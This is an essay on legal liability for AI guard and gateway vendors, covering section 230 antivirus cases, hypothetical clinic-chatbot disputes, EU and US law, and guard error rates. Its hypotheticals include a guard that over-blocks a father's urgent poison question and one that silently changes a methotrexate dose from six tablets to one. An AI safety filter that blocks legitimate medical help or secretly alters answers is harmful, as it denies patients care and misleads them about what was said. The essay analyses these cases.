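In the Northern District of California's *Asurvio LP v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2020), Davila found that a secondary service mentioned in the fine print did not make Asurvio a security company. He also rejected the argument that the two companies competed because both sold to people who wanted their computers to run faster, since almost any software developer could then get around the immunity. On this reading, the exception covers only direct competitors. In *Section 230 Protects Classifying Non-Competitive Software as a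 Threat*, Goldman welcomes the result but complains that judges are now creating a small version of antitrust law within section 230.

### The label can matter as much as the block

Malwarebytes argued in its *Reply Brief in Support of Certiorari* (2020) that the 2019 decision in the Enigma case threatened user choice and internet security, but the Supreme Court declined to review it. Davila then dismissed the suit a second time, ruling that Malwarebytes had only expressed opinions about Enigma's products.

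The Ninth Circuit reversed the district court again in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023). The majority held that when a security company calls a rival's product "malicious" or a "threat", it is making a factual claim that a court can check. It found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim. The ruling let Enigma pursue a false advertising claim under the federal Lanham Act. Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, thought all these labels were opinions and that the decision would deter security companies from using them.

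A false advertising claim requires an advertisement, and it isn't obvious that a virus warning is one. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Davila let the claim proceed. Malwarebytes had allegedly shown the warnings during a free trial, next to a button marked "Upgrade Now". Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, considers this a difficult edge case, since the button offered to sell a service and not just more information. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, has no such doubts and thinks the judge got it wrong. Nearly eight years after Enigma sued Malwarebytes, they were still arguing about whether the case could go ahead.

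These rulings give guard vendors a legal incentive to use vague labels. A vendor that reports "unrecognised agent" is less exposed to lawsuits than one that reports "malicious agent", but the clinic's administrator learns less from the vaguer label.

### How the statute fits an AI guard

No court seems to have applied Part (B) to an AI guard yet. The antivirus cases settle some of the questions about how it would apply, but the harder ones remain open.

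A hosted guard vendor should easily qualify as an "interactive computer service". Its software filters content, and its customers connect to its servers every time they send a message for checking, a much closer connection than Kaspersky's customers had through updates. Gateways have a good claim too, because the definition of an access software provider also covers tools that transmit, forward or organise content. A vendor has a weaker claim if its guard runs entirely on the clinic's own machines and never contacts the vendor. It could argue that its software helps many users reach the clinic's server, but the Zango ruling relied on users' access to Kaspersky's own servers.

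A model's answer probably counts as "material" under section 230(c)(2). The neighbouring provision, section 230(c)(1), protects companies only for information that somebody else provided, so applying it to a chatbot raises the difficult question of who provided the chatbot's words. Section 230(c)(2) has no such limit, so a vendor that blocks an answer shouldn't have to prove whether the clinic, the model provider or the patient wrote it.

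Blocking a prompt is harder to fit under the statute than blocking an answer. If an input guard stops the patient's question, the model never writes an answer, so it's odd to say the guard restricted access to one. The vendor could reply that it restricted the model's access to the question. A court might well accept this, since otherwise the statute would protect a vendor for blocking a bad answer but not for preventing one. The wording gives little guidance because it was written for web pages that already existed.

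The law's wording fits rewriting worst. Part (B) covers the means to "restrict access to" material. Replacing a patient's name with a tag restricts access to the name. Changing "six tablets" to "one tablet" restricts access to the original number, but it also supplies a new number, which might hurt somebody.

Lawyers have begun to worry about this in other settings. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, asks whether platforms could lose their immunity if their features modify users' content or generate new outputs. Another firm, Proskauer, points to a 2025 appeals ruling that denied EZ Lynk section 230 protection at an early stage of its case. The company had allegedly contributed to unlawful software for defeating emissions controls. The ruling depended on who counts as a "developer" of content, so it is only an analogy, but a guard that writes part of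 an answer looks rather like a developer.

### Three disputes at the clinic

A father finds his toddler with an open packet of tablets and asks a clinic's chatbot how many would be dangerous. The model drafts a correct answer that includes the phone number for poison control. The vendor's guard misclassifies the question as a sign of suicidal intent and blocks the answer, and the father loses twenty minutes looking elsewhere. He sues the vendor and the clinic.

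The vendor has a strong defence under Part (B) because it considered instructions on overdosing objectionable, and the provision doesn't require its classifier to be accurate. The clinic would rely on Part (A) and could probably show good faith, since it had an obvious reason to want such a filter.

The father's best reply is that he is suing over the clinic's care, not the block. The clinic invited patients to ask about medicines and then left one without an emergency number, which sounds like poor medical care. The antivirus cases concerned lost customers, not injured children, and don't settle whether a judge would accept this distinction. In his Zango opinion, Fisher quoted another court that doubted whether a law meant to protect companies from lawsuits by the creators of offensive material should also defeat claims by victims.

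The clinic might also sue the vendor, for instance if their contract promised a low false-alarm rate. The Ninth Circuit has suggested that section 230(c)(2) can defeat a contract claim over a deleted post. A promise about how well a filter works seems different, and a sensible clinic would want that promise in writing anyway.

Suppose the clinic buys an appointment-booking agent from a company that also sells guards, and the clinic's own guard labels the agent's tool calls "malicious" and blocks them. In the western states, the rival company could use the 2019 Enigma ruling to get past an early motion to dismiss if it specifically alleged that the guard's vendor had acted to suppress competition. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that ruling.

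If the agent's maker sold only booking software, the vendor would probably keep its immunity under the Asurvio ruling. But it is already hard to separate competitors from other companies in this market. Cloudflare sells a gateway with guardrails, and larger companies have bought many of the small security firms. A company that sells agents with built-in guards competes with guard vendors much more directly than Asurvio competed with Malwarebytes.

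A vendor that lost the immunity could still win the case by proving that the agent had been copying patient records to an unknown server. But it would have to prove this in court, at its own expense, after turning over its internal emails.

A doctor prescribes a patient 15 mg of methotrexate once a week, which is six 2.5 mg tablets. She asks the model how many to take, and it correctly answers six. The guard has a rule against high doses of dangerous drugs, so it changes "six" to "one" without any sign of the edit. Her arthritis gets worse for two months before anyone notices.

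The vendor has a weak defense here because its product supplied the word "one," and no part of section 230(c)(2) plainly protects a company for supplying false information of its own. If the guard had instead deleted the number and told her to ask a pharmacist, the vendor could have described that as restricting access. The vendor's best argument is that the edit was an unusual kind of filtering, and that Part (B) covers "any action" taken to provide filtering tools. Accepting this argument would let guard vendors attribute their own words to a doctor, so I expect most judges would resist it.

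### What European law protects instead

Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act resembles section 230(c)(2) but has a different purpose. Under the Act, companies that carry, cache or host other people's information are exempt from liability for illegal content if they meet certain conditions. Article 7 lets them look for illegal content voluntarily without losing that exemption, as long as they do it "in good faith and in a diligent manner". This addresses the problem Prodigy had in 1995, when its attempt to filter content made it responsible for whatever it missed.

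Article 7 doesn't protect a company from claims over lawful content that the company blocked. If the father lived in Brussels, the vendor couldn't use Article 7 as a defense against his claim, because advice about a poisoned toddler isn't illegal content. The outcome would depend on the contracts and national law. Article 7 also has no equivalent of "otherwise objectionable", so it has little relevance to a guard that blocks rude or off-topic answers.

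Other parts of the Act discourage over-blocking. Article 14 requires intermediaries to describe their restrictions in their terms and to apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Hosting companies generally must give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and larger platforms must also handle complaints.

It is unclear how much of this applies to guard vendors. The Act's exemptions cover information that a customer provides, and an answer written by a model does not fit that description neatly. A gateway that only forwards messages is easier to classify as an intermediary. But a company that merely carries information loses its exemption if it modifies that information, so silently editing messages would cause difficulties in Europe too.

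### Whether the immunity should be broad

Goldman, a law professor who joined a brief supporting Malwarebytes, argues for broad immunity on practical grounds. Security companies classify huge numbers of programs, and many of those they flag deserve it. The makers of flagged programs have money at stake and can easily allege an improper motive, though such motives are hard to prove. If every allegation leads to years of litigation, a cautious vendor will stop flagging anyone who might sue. Goldman expects that security companies will never flag one another again, even when a rival's product is a scam.

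A small guard vendor shouldn't need enough money for several years of legal fees before it can block an untrustworthy medical agent. Without some immunity, vendors would be most lenient with the companies most willing to sue, which are unlikely to be the most honest ones.

The Ninth Circuit weakened this protection in August, when it held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case early, but if the judge refuses, it usually can't appeal until the case is over. The dispute was about social media and children, but the reasoning covers section 230 as a whole. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) quotes a passage in which the judges acknowledge that earlier opinions sometimes used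 the phrase "immunity from suit", but call that usage loose and not binding. EFF argues that the decision contradicts the statute's text, its aims and the court's own earlier rulings. A large cloud company can afford to litigate until a final judgment, but a start-up might have to settle.

The case against broad immunity is that the vendor's mistakes harm other people. The court treated the ability of Zango's customers to uninstall Kaspersky as an adequate remedy, but the father didn't choose the clinic's guard and can't uninstall it. He may not know it exists, and the clinic is unlikely to change vendors because of one complaint, so competition among vendors protects him much less than it protects the clinic.

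This argument is incomplete, because Congress clearly meant to let parents filter what their children see without asking the children's permission. But an adult asking about medicine has a stronger claim than a child to know that someone has withheld an answer.

Immunity seems justified when people can see the blocking. A father who reads "a safety filter stopped this answer, call poison control" has lost much less than one who gets a vague apology, and he knows what to complain about. Immunity for secret blocking is harder to defend, because people who never hear about a decision can't object to it or switch vendors in response. Fisher suggested that courts might limit Part (B) to blocking done in good faith, or to blocking consistent with the user's choice. The second limit would have been simple to apply to Kaspersky, whose buyer and user were normally the same person. At the clinic, a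 court would first have to decide whether the user was the clinic or the patient.

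## Legal responsibility when harm gets through

The immunity for blocking does not protect a vendor whose guard failed to block. Suppose the guard misses a chatbot's wrong advice to take methotrexate every day, and a clinic's patient follows it for nine days and spends three weeks in hospital. Four companies are involved: the developer whose model wrote the answer, the gateway that carried it, the vendor whose guard let it through, and the clinic that offered her the chatbot.

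The clinic is the easiest of the four to hold responsible almost everywhere, and a gateway that only forwards messages is the hardest. The guard vendor is in between, but it becomes more exposed to claims in Europe on December 9, 2026, the deadline for new product liability rules.

### Working out what failed

"The guard missed it" can describe several different failures, and a court would need to know which one happened.

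| What the logs show | Who looks most responsible |
|---|---|
| The clinic's software never sent answers to the guard | The clinic |
| The guard was down and a fail-open setting let the answer through | The clinic for the setting, perhaps the vendor for the outage |
| The guard had no rule about doses | The clinic, unless the vendor sold the guard as a check on medical advice |
| The guard had a rule but scored the answer too low | The vendor, or whoever chose the threshold |
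| The guard flagged the answer and nothing acted on the flag | The clinic |
| An automatic update broke a rule that used to work | The vendor |

The clinic appears often in this table because it makes most of the decisions about how to use the guard. It is also the company the patient knows about.

The closest real case, described in DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), involved a German medical practice whose website chatbot allegedly told visitors, falsely, that the practice's doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible for what the chatbot said, regardless of what data had gone into it, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The case was about misleading advertising, and nobody was injured. A Canadian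 decision in 2024 reached a similar result, but DLA Piper knew of no American equivalent as of June 2026.

California's AB 316, a statute DLA Piper also discusses, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The clinic could still argue that someone else, such as the guard vendor, was partly at fault.

In an American court, the patient would probably accuse the clinic of negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The clinic might reply that it had bought software to check the answers. A judge in California rejected a similar argument in March 2026, in a case about scam adverts on Facebook. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the adverts. The judge answered that Meta had chosen to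 use the software and so couldn't use it to claim ignorance. The post criticises this reasoning as superficial, because the judge never explained when a machine "knows" something. Even so, a clinic that let software check medical advice shouldn't count on a court being more sympathetic.

The patient has no contract with the guard vendor, so she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care. American courts sometimes find such a duty when a company carelessly performs a service meant to protect other people, especially if its client relied on that service. Her case would be strong if the vendor had sold the clinic a medication check and the clinic had stopped asking a pharmacist to review answers as a result. It would be weak if the vendor had sold a filter for insults and prompt injection, because that filter was never supposed to check doses.

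According to DLA Piper, people who sue AI developers over harm to their mental health mostly rely on product liability. This patient could try the same. The developer would reply that it had supplied a general-purpose model and that the clinic had decided to let it advise on dangerous medicines. The gateway provider would point out that its software delivered the message it was given.

### Section 230(c)(1) and text that a model wrote

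American defendants would probably raise section 230(c)(1), the best-known internet safe harbour. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Reason gives the standard example of a defamatory Facebook post, for which the author is responsible and Meta isn't.

The developer has the weakest claim to this protection, because its own model generated the answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content goes beyond what the law protects, according to GZERO Media. The courts have yet to settle the question. Fortune (2025) reports that a Senate bill would have denied AI companies immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection.

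The Facebook case, Bouck v. Meta, is the most useful guidance so far. Scammers had promoted Chinese penny stocks using adverts that Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped to write. The judge held that the scammers had inspired the wording but that it was "still the creation of Meta", so section 230 didn't protect the company at that stage. On the same day, in Suddeth v. Meta, he dismissed a similar suit whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts. In June he dismissed Bouck too, because federal securities law barred it.

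The operator of a gateway that only forwards messages resembles Meta in the Suddeth case. The model provider is "somebody else" to the operator, so the operator can have a good defence even if the developer has none. If the gateway rewrites answers, its operator is more like Meta in the Bouck case, at least for the words the gateway adds.

I doubt the clinic could avoid liability by arguing, like the gateway, that it didn't write the answer. The clinic wrote the chatbot's standing instructions, supplied the prescription list and presented the chatbot as part of its own service. Its duty to look after patients also doesn't depend on whether it published anything.

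The guard vendor could argue that the patient is suing it over a decision about whether to withhold someone else's content. Courts have often treated such decisions as publishers' decisions, which section 230(c)(1) protects. The patient would reply that she is suing over a safety product that didn't work. Her description seems more accurate, particularly if the vendor had promised to catch wrong doses, but a court could go either way.

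A vendor shouldn't lose its section 230 protection merely because its guard uses AI. Crowell & Moring cite Ryan v. X Corp., a 2024 ruling in which a federal court in California held that a website kept this protection when it moderated content with generative AI. They also cite Anderson v. TikTok, in which an appeals court that year denied TikTok protection for recommending a dangerous video to a child. Other courts had protected recommendation algorithms, so it matters where the plaintiff sues.

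### The copyright safe harbour and Cox v. Sony

American copyright law has separate rules. They wouldn't help the injured patient, but gateways also carry requests for song lyrics and book chapters. The Supreme Court recently decided a major case about companies that carry other people's infringing material.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created four safe harbours, for transmitting, caching, hosting and linking to material. To qualify for any of them, a company must have and apply a reasonable policy for terminating customers who infringe repeatedly. For all but transmission, it must also follow a notice-and-takedown procedure, in which the copyright owner reports infringing material and the company promptly removes it. No company has to monitor its service for infringement.

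Takedown works much better for stored files than for chatbots. A gateway could delete a stored copy of some lyrics, but the model might generate them again for another user.

Cox, an internet provider, did little about repeat infringers. Record companies sent it 163,148 notices of infringement over two years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Its thirteen-strike policy started with polite warnings, and it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. It cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. An appeals court ruled that Cox had forfeited the safe harbour, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

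On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously found for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve particular customers known to infringe isn't enough.

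Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two grounds. She would have kept the older rule against aiding and abetting, under which a company can be liable if it helps a wrongdoer on purpose. Cox would still not have been liable under that rule, because it knew only which connection had been used, not which person in a household or hospital had downloaded the music. She also warned that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete, since internet providers no longer had any realistic liability to be protected from.

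The operator of a hosted gateway would be more exposed to liability than Cox under Sotomayor's approach, because it can read every request made with a key. If a customer's application did nothing except reproduce new novels, the operator could hardly deny knowing. Under the majority's rule, that knowledge wouldn't matter unless the operator had encouraged the copying or built its service for that purpose.

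*Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) defends the decision as a workable rule and compares internet providers to power companies, which also serve pirates. Ochoa thinks the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no contact with buyers of its video recorders after the sale, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could end it. I find Ochoa's argument more persuasive when applied to gateways, because they can refuse a single request without cutting anyone off.

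The decision also leaves open a claim of vicarious liability, which applies when a company could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it. Cox had escaped this claim on appeal because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. OpenRouter takes a percentage of what its customers spend, so it earns a little more from every infringing request. That might not be enough, because a court could ask whether customers came for the chance to infringe. But a gateway paid by volume has a weaker defence than Cox had.

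The Court's copyright ruling doesn't protect anyone from the patient's claim, which would rest on state injury law. She could accuse the guard vendor of its own carelessness instead of helping someone else do wrong. The Court was interpreting the Copyright Act, which doesn't mention liability for other people's infringement, and it refused to go beyond its earlier copyright cases. It drew support from patent law because the two fields are historically related. Even trademark law may be different, because the Court's existing trademark test, as Ochoa points out, is almost identical to the one it rejected for copyright. The Congressional Research Service does expect the ruling to help AI companies when their users infringe copyright, according to its report *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

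### Conduits, caches and hosts in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts intermediaries from liability under conditions that differ across three categories of intermediary. Unlike the American copyright rules, the exemptions apply to most kinds of unlawful content.

A "mere conduit" transmits information, and is exempt from liability if it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. A caching service stores information temporarily so that other users who ask for it get it faster. To be exempt, it must leave the information unchanged, keep it up to date, and remove it promptly when it learns that the original is gone. A hosting service stores information at a customer's request, and is exempt unless it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly.

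A gateway that forwards each request to the model the clinic named fits the first category fairly well. But many vendors advertise that their gateways pick the cheapest or fastest model automatically. Such a gateway arguably chooses who receives the prompt, so it could lose the exemption because of a feature unrelated to content.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a gateway stores answers and reuses them for similar questions, as some do to save money. Suppose one patient takes six methotrexate tablets a week and another takes three, and both ask, "How many do I take this week?" A gateway that compared only the questions could tell the second patient to take six. The text would be exactly what the model wrote, but it was written in answer to the first patient's question. The caching exemption was presumably written for cases where the second user asks for the same thing as the first.

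| What the gateway does | Section 230(c)(1) | American copyright safe harbour | EU category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards messages unchanged | Probably protects it | Transmission | Mere conduit, unless it picks the model |
| Reuses stored answers | Probably, for identical requests; doubtful for similar ones | Caching, with difficulty | Caching, for identical requests |
| Edits answers | Not for the words it adds | None fits well | None |

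Hosting would fit a gateway's logs better than its traffic, since the gateway stores them at the customer's request.

German courts have also begun to deny these protections to companies whose AI composes the text. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that ordinary search results get lenient treatment because people couldn't use the internet without them. The court thought people could manage without the summaries, which made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It also rejected the argument that users should have checked the sources. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, concludes that once a court treats AI output as the company's own statement, the usual exemptions apply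 only to a limited extent, if at all. Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management.

This reasoning makes liability more likely for the clinic and the developer than for the gateway. The Munich court focused on who had introduced and controlled the system, and a gateway that only forwards requests did neither.

### Software as a defective product

The patient's claim against the guard vendor is strongest in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet.

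Its preamble says that information is not a product, which could weaken the patient's claim. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

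The developer would compare the chatbot's wrong dose to the newspaper column's horseradish advice. The patient could reply that the column was fixed text written by a person, while the chatbot's answer came from running faulty software. I think she has the better argument, though no court seems to have decided the point under the new directive.

A guard vendor would find the horseradish defence harder to use, because people use a guard to detect things rather than to get information. The directive requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed at that purpose, and its preamble gives a smoke alarm as the example. It may therefore be easier to treat the guard as a defective product than to treat the model that made the mistake as one.

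That doesn't make the vendor liable for every miss. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and nobody can reasonably expect a guard to catch everything. Courts would look at how the vendor presented the guard and what it was for. A general hate speech filter could miss the methotrexate answer without being defective, but a guard marketed to clinics as a dose checker probably couldn't.

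The patient could sue the vendor as the maker of a product or of a component. A component maker is liable if its part made the whole product defective and the main manufacturer had agreed to include it. The vendor might object that the model's mistake made the chatbot dangerous. It also has a defence if the fault lay in the chatbot's design or in the clinic's instructions, for example if the clinic had set the threshold too high or ignored the flags.

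The clinic may count as a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who puts their own name on a product. It would then be liable for defective components it chose to include. The rules don't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who published a guard this way would be exempt, but a company that built the guard into a commercial product would be liable for it.

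When several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to argue about shares. She also gets help with evidence:

- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. If the vendor fails to comply, the court presumes that the guard was defective.
- If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect was likely.
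- A vendor normally escapes liability for a defect that appeared after the sale, but it can't use this defence for software updates under its control. A vendor that updates its filters automatically therefore stays responsible for them.

The second rule could matter most when a vendor deletes messages immediately to protect privacy. The vendor can't disclose logs it doesn't have, but a court could conclude from their absence that the patient faces excessive difficulty.

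The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this distinction with JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. If the clinic's agent ordered the wrong drug and the patient swallowed it, she could have a claim under the directive, but she would need to rely on another law if the agent ordered forty boxes by mistake and charged her for them.

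Governments had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other countries had drafts. The directive covers products first sold or put into service after December 8, a date that a correction to the text moved one day earlier. Older chatbots stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes them so much that they count as new products. In countries that miss the deadline, the patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and would have to wait for the national law.

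The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to help people who sue over careless use of AI, but later withdrew it. Some members of the European Parliament want it back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with one of them, Brando Benifei, about the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still divided in late October.

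### What the AI Act asks of suppliers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone gets hurt and doesn't itself give the patient compensation. Under Article 25, a company that supplies tools, services or components for a "high-risk" AI system must have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to meet its own obligations. A commercial guard would probably qualify as one of these tools. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are mostly exempt.

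Article 25 can also turn a deployer into a provider. If the clinic changed the purpose of a general-purpose chatbot so that it became high-risk, the clinic would take on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The clinic would then need the guard vendor's cooperation, and Article 25 would give it a legal reason to demand that cooperation.

The clinic's chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but it could be if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification. That is quite possible for software that tells patients how much of a drug to take.

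Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The clinic must already tell patients that they are talking to an AI. That transparency rule took effect on August 2, 2026, when the authorities also began enforcing the Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

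### Three American laws that stop at the developer

The new state laws on advanced AI mostly do not address gateways. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three place their main duties on large frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California defines these as companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

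On current estimates, OpenRouter fails both of the law's tests, which are training frontier models and earning enough revenue. Cloudflare earns enough but doesn't train frontier models. Google passes both and also sells a guard, but the law covers it because of its models. A company that sold only the guard would have no duties under the law.

The developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws are aimed at harm on a far larger scale than a patient's overdose. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

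These laws might still affect gateways indirectly. A developer that has to report incidents quickly could require the gateways that resell its models to tell it about any incidents, and a gateway that refused might lose access to the models. But this would be a private arrangement that no regulator could enforce against the gateway under these laws.

### Who pays in the end

Contracts usually determine how the companies divide the cost of harm. Business software contracts commonly cap a vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and they often exclude indirect losses. Larger customers may negotiate a higher cap for data leaks, but a small clinic will probably accept the standard terms.

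Suppose the clinic pays its guard vendor $500 a month and the patient wins $300,000 from the clinic. With a twelve-month cap, the clinic can recover at most $6,000 from the vendor, even if a court finds the guard mostly to blame. The clinic or its insurer pays the other $294,000.

The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it. She can sue the vendor directly if the law gives her a claim, and the European directive forbids companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Their contracts can still partly determine how they divide the loss among themselves afterwards. The directive allows a manufacturer to waive its right to recover anything from a small software supplier, defined in EU law as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A small vendor owned by a large company doesn't qualify. For bigger suppliers, national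 law determines how far the cap applies.

There is a reasonable case for caps. A vendor that charges $500 a month can't insure every patient of every clinic for that price, and without a cap it might refuse to sell to clinics at all. But a cap this low also means the vendor loses very little when its guard fails, and third-party enforcement is supposed to correct that weakness in vendors' incentives.

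*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why it is hard to do much better through contracts alone. Several companies jointly produce a modern AI system's behaviour, and each can usually see only its immediate neighbours in the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". The clinic knows its guard vendor but may not know which model the vendor's classifier is built on, or who supplied its training data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that researchers still have relatively little evidence about which companies depend on which.

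*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also points out that a risk may arise only from how the parts interact. A model that sometimes garbles doses and a guard that judges one message at a time might each be acceptable alone. The paper suggests dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

By those measures the clinic would still carry much of the blame, since it chose to give out medical advice by chatbot. The guard vendor's share would depend a good deal on what it had learned from other clinics. If it serves four hundred clinics and three have already reported the same methotrexate mistake, it knows about the mistake when the other 397 don't, and it could have fixed the rule for all of them.

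## Filter errors and what outsiders can check

Clinics that use a guard hear little about its mistakes, and patients, researchers and regulators hear even less, so it is hard for anyone outside the vendor to find out how often a guard is wrong.

Two rates measure a guard's errors. The over-blocking rate (or false positive rate) is the share of legitimate requests that the guard blocks. The under-blocking rate (or false negative rate) is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. Even when both rates are low, most of the requests a guard blocks can be legitimate.

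### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a guard checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The guard receives 999 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so even a good guard with a small error rate on legitimate requests will wrongly flag many of them.

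Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the guard's precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, where p is the share of requests that are harmful:

precision = (p × share of harmful requests caught) ÷ (p × share of harmful requests caught + (1 − p) × over-blocking rate)

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

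| Assumption | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests stopped | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The guard catches 99% of harmful requests | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 requests is harmful | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 is harmful | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

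Catching more harmful requests hardly changes the precision. Precision depends much more on over-blocking and on how common harmful requests are, which depends on the customer, not on the guard. Even at 0.5%, the upper end of what Lakera says its customers typically see, about five in six flags would be wrong in this example.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because a guard that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of requests, while this guard is right about 99.0%.

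Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If the guard asks patients to rephrase, 9,990 people lose half a minute each, which may be worth it to stop 950 harmful requests. If the clinic sends flagged messages to a nurse, she has to read more than eleven, on average, to find a harmful one, and may stop reading them carefully. If a law made the gateway report every flag to the police, they would receive more than ten innocent requests for each harmful one.

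### Who gets blocked by mistake

Filter errors cluster around certain subjects and ways of writing. If they fell at random, a patient who sent the clinic's chatbot twenty messages would have about an 18% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested several guards placed in front of AI models, using high-risk medical requests and benign clinical questions. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful requests, so a clinic that compared only those rates would see little difference between them. But Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. At those rates, Llama Guard would block about 64,000 of every million legitimate requests, and ShieldGemma about 13,000.

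Dialect can matter even more. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators on 4,616 prompts in standard American English, a little over half of them harmless, and on versions of each prompt that an AI model had rewritten in five other dialects. An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. One prompt was for a black and white photograph of an unmade bed. Rewriting it in African American English raised its score from 0.07 to 0.69, above the filter's threshold of 0.5.

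Indian English made almost no difference to NSFW-T, and Jamaican English made it flag fewer harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged a harmless prompt, but it caught only 30% of the harmful ones in standard English, and 3 to 5 percentage points less in African American and Jamaican English.

To test whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The dialects had an effect that the typos didn't explain. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each dialect removed the gap, so the fault seems to lie in the training data. Machine-generated dialect may be more pronounced than what people really write, in which case the true gap would be smaller.

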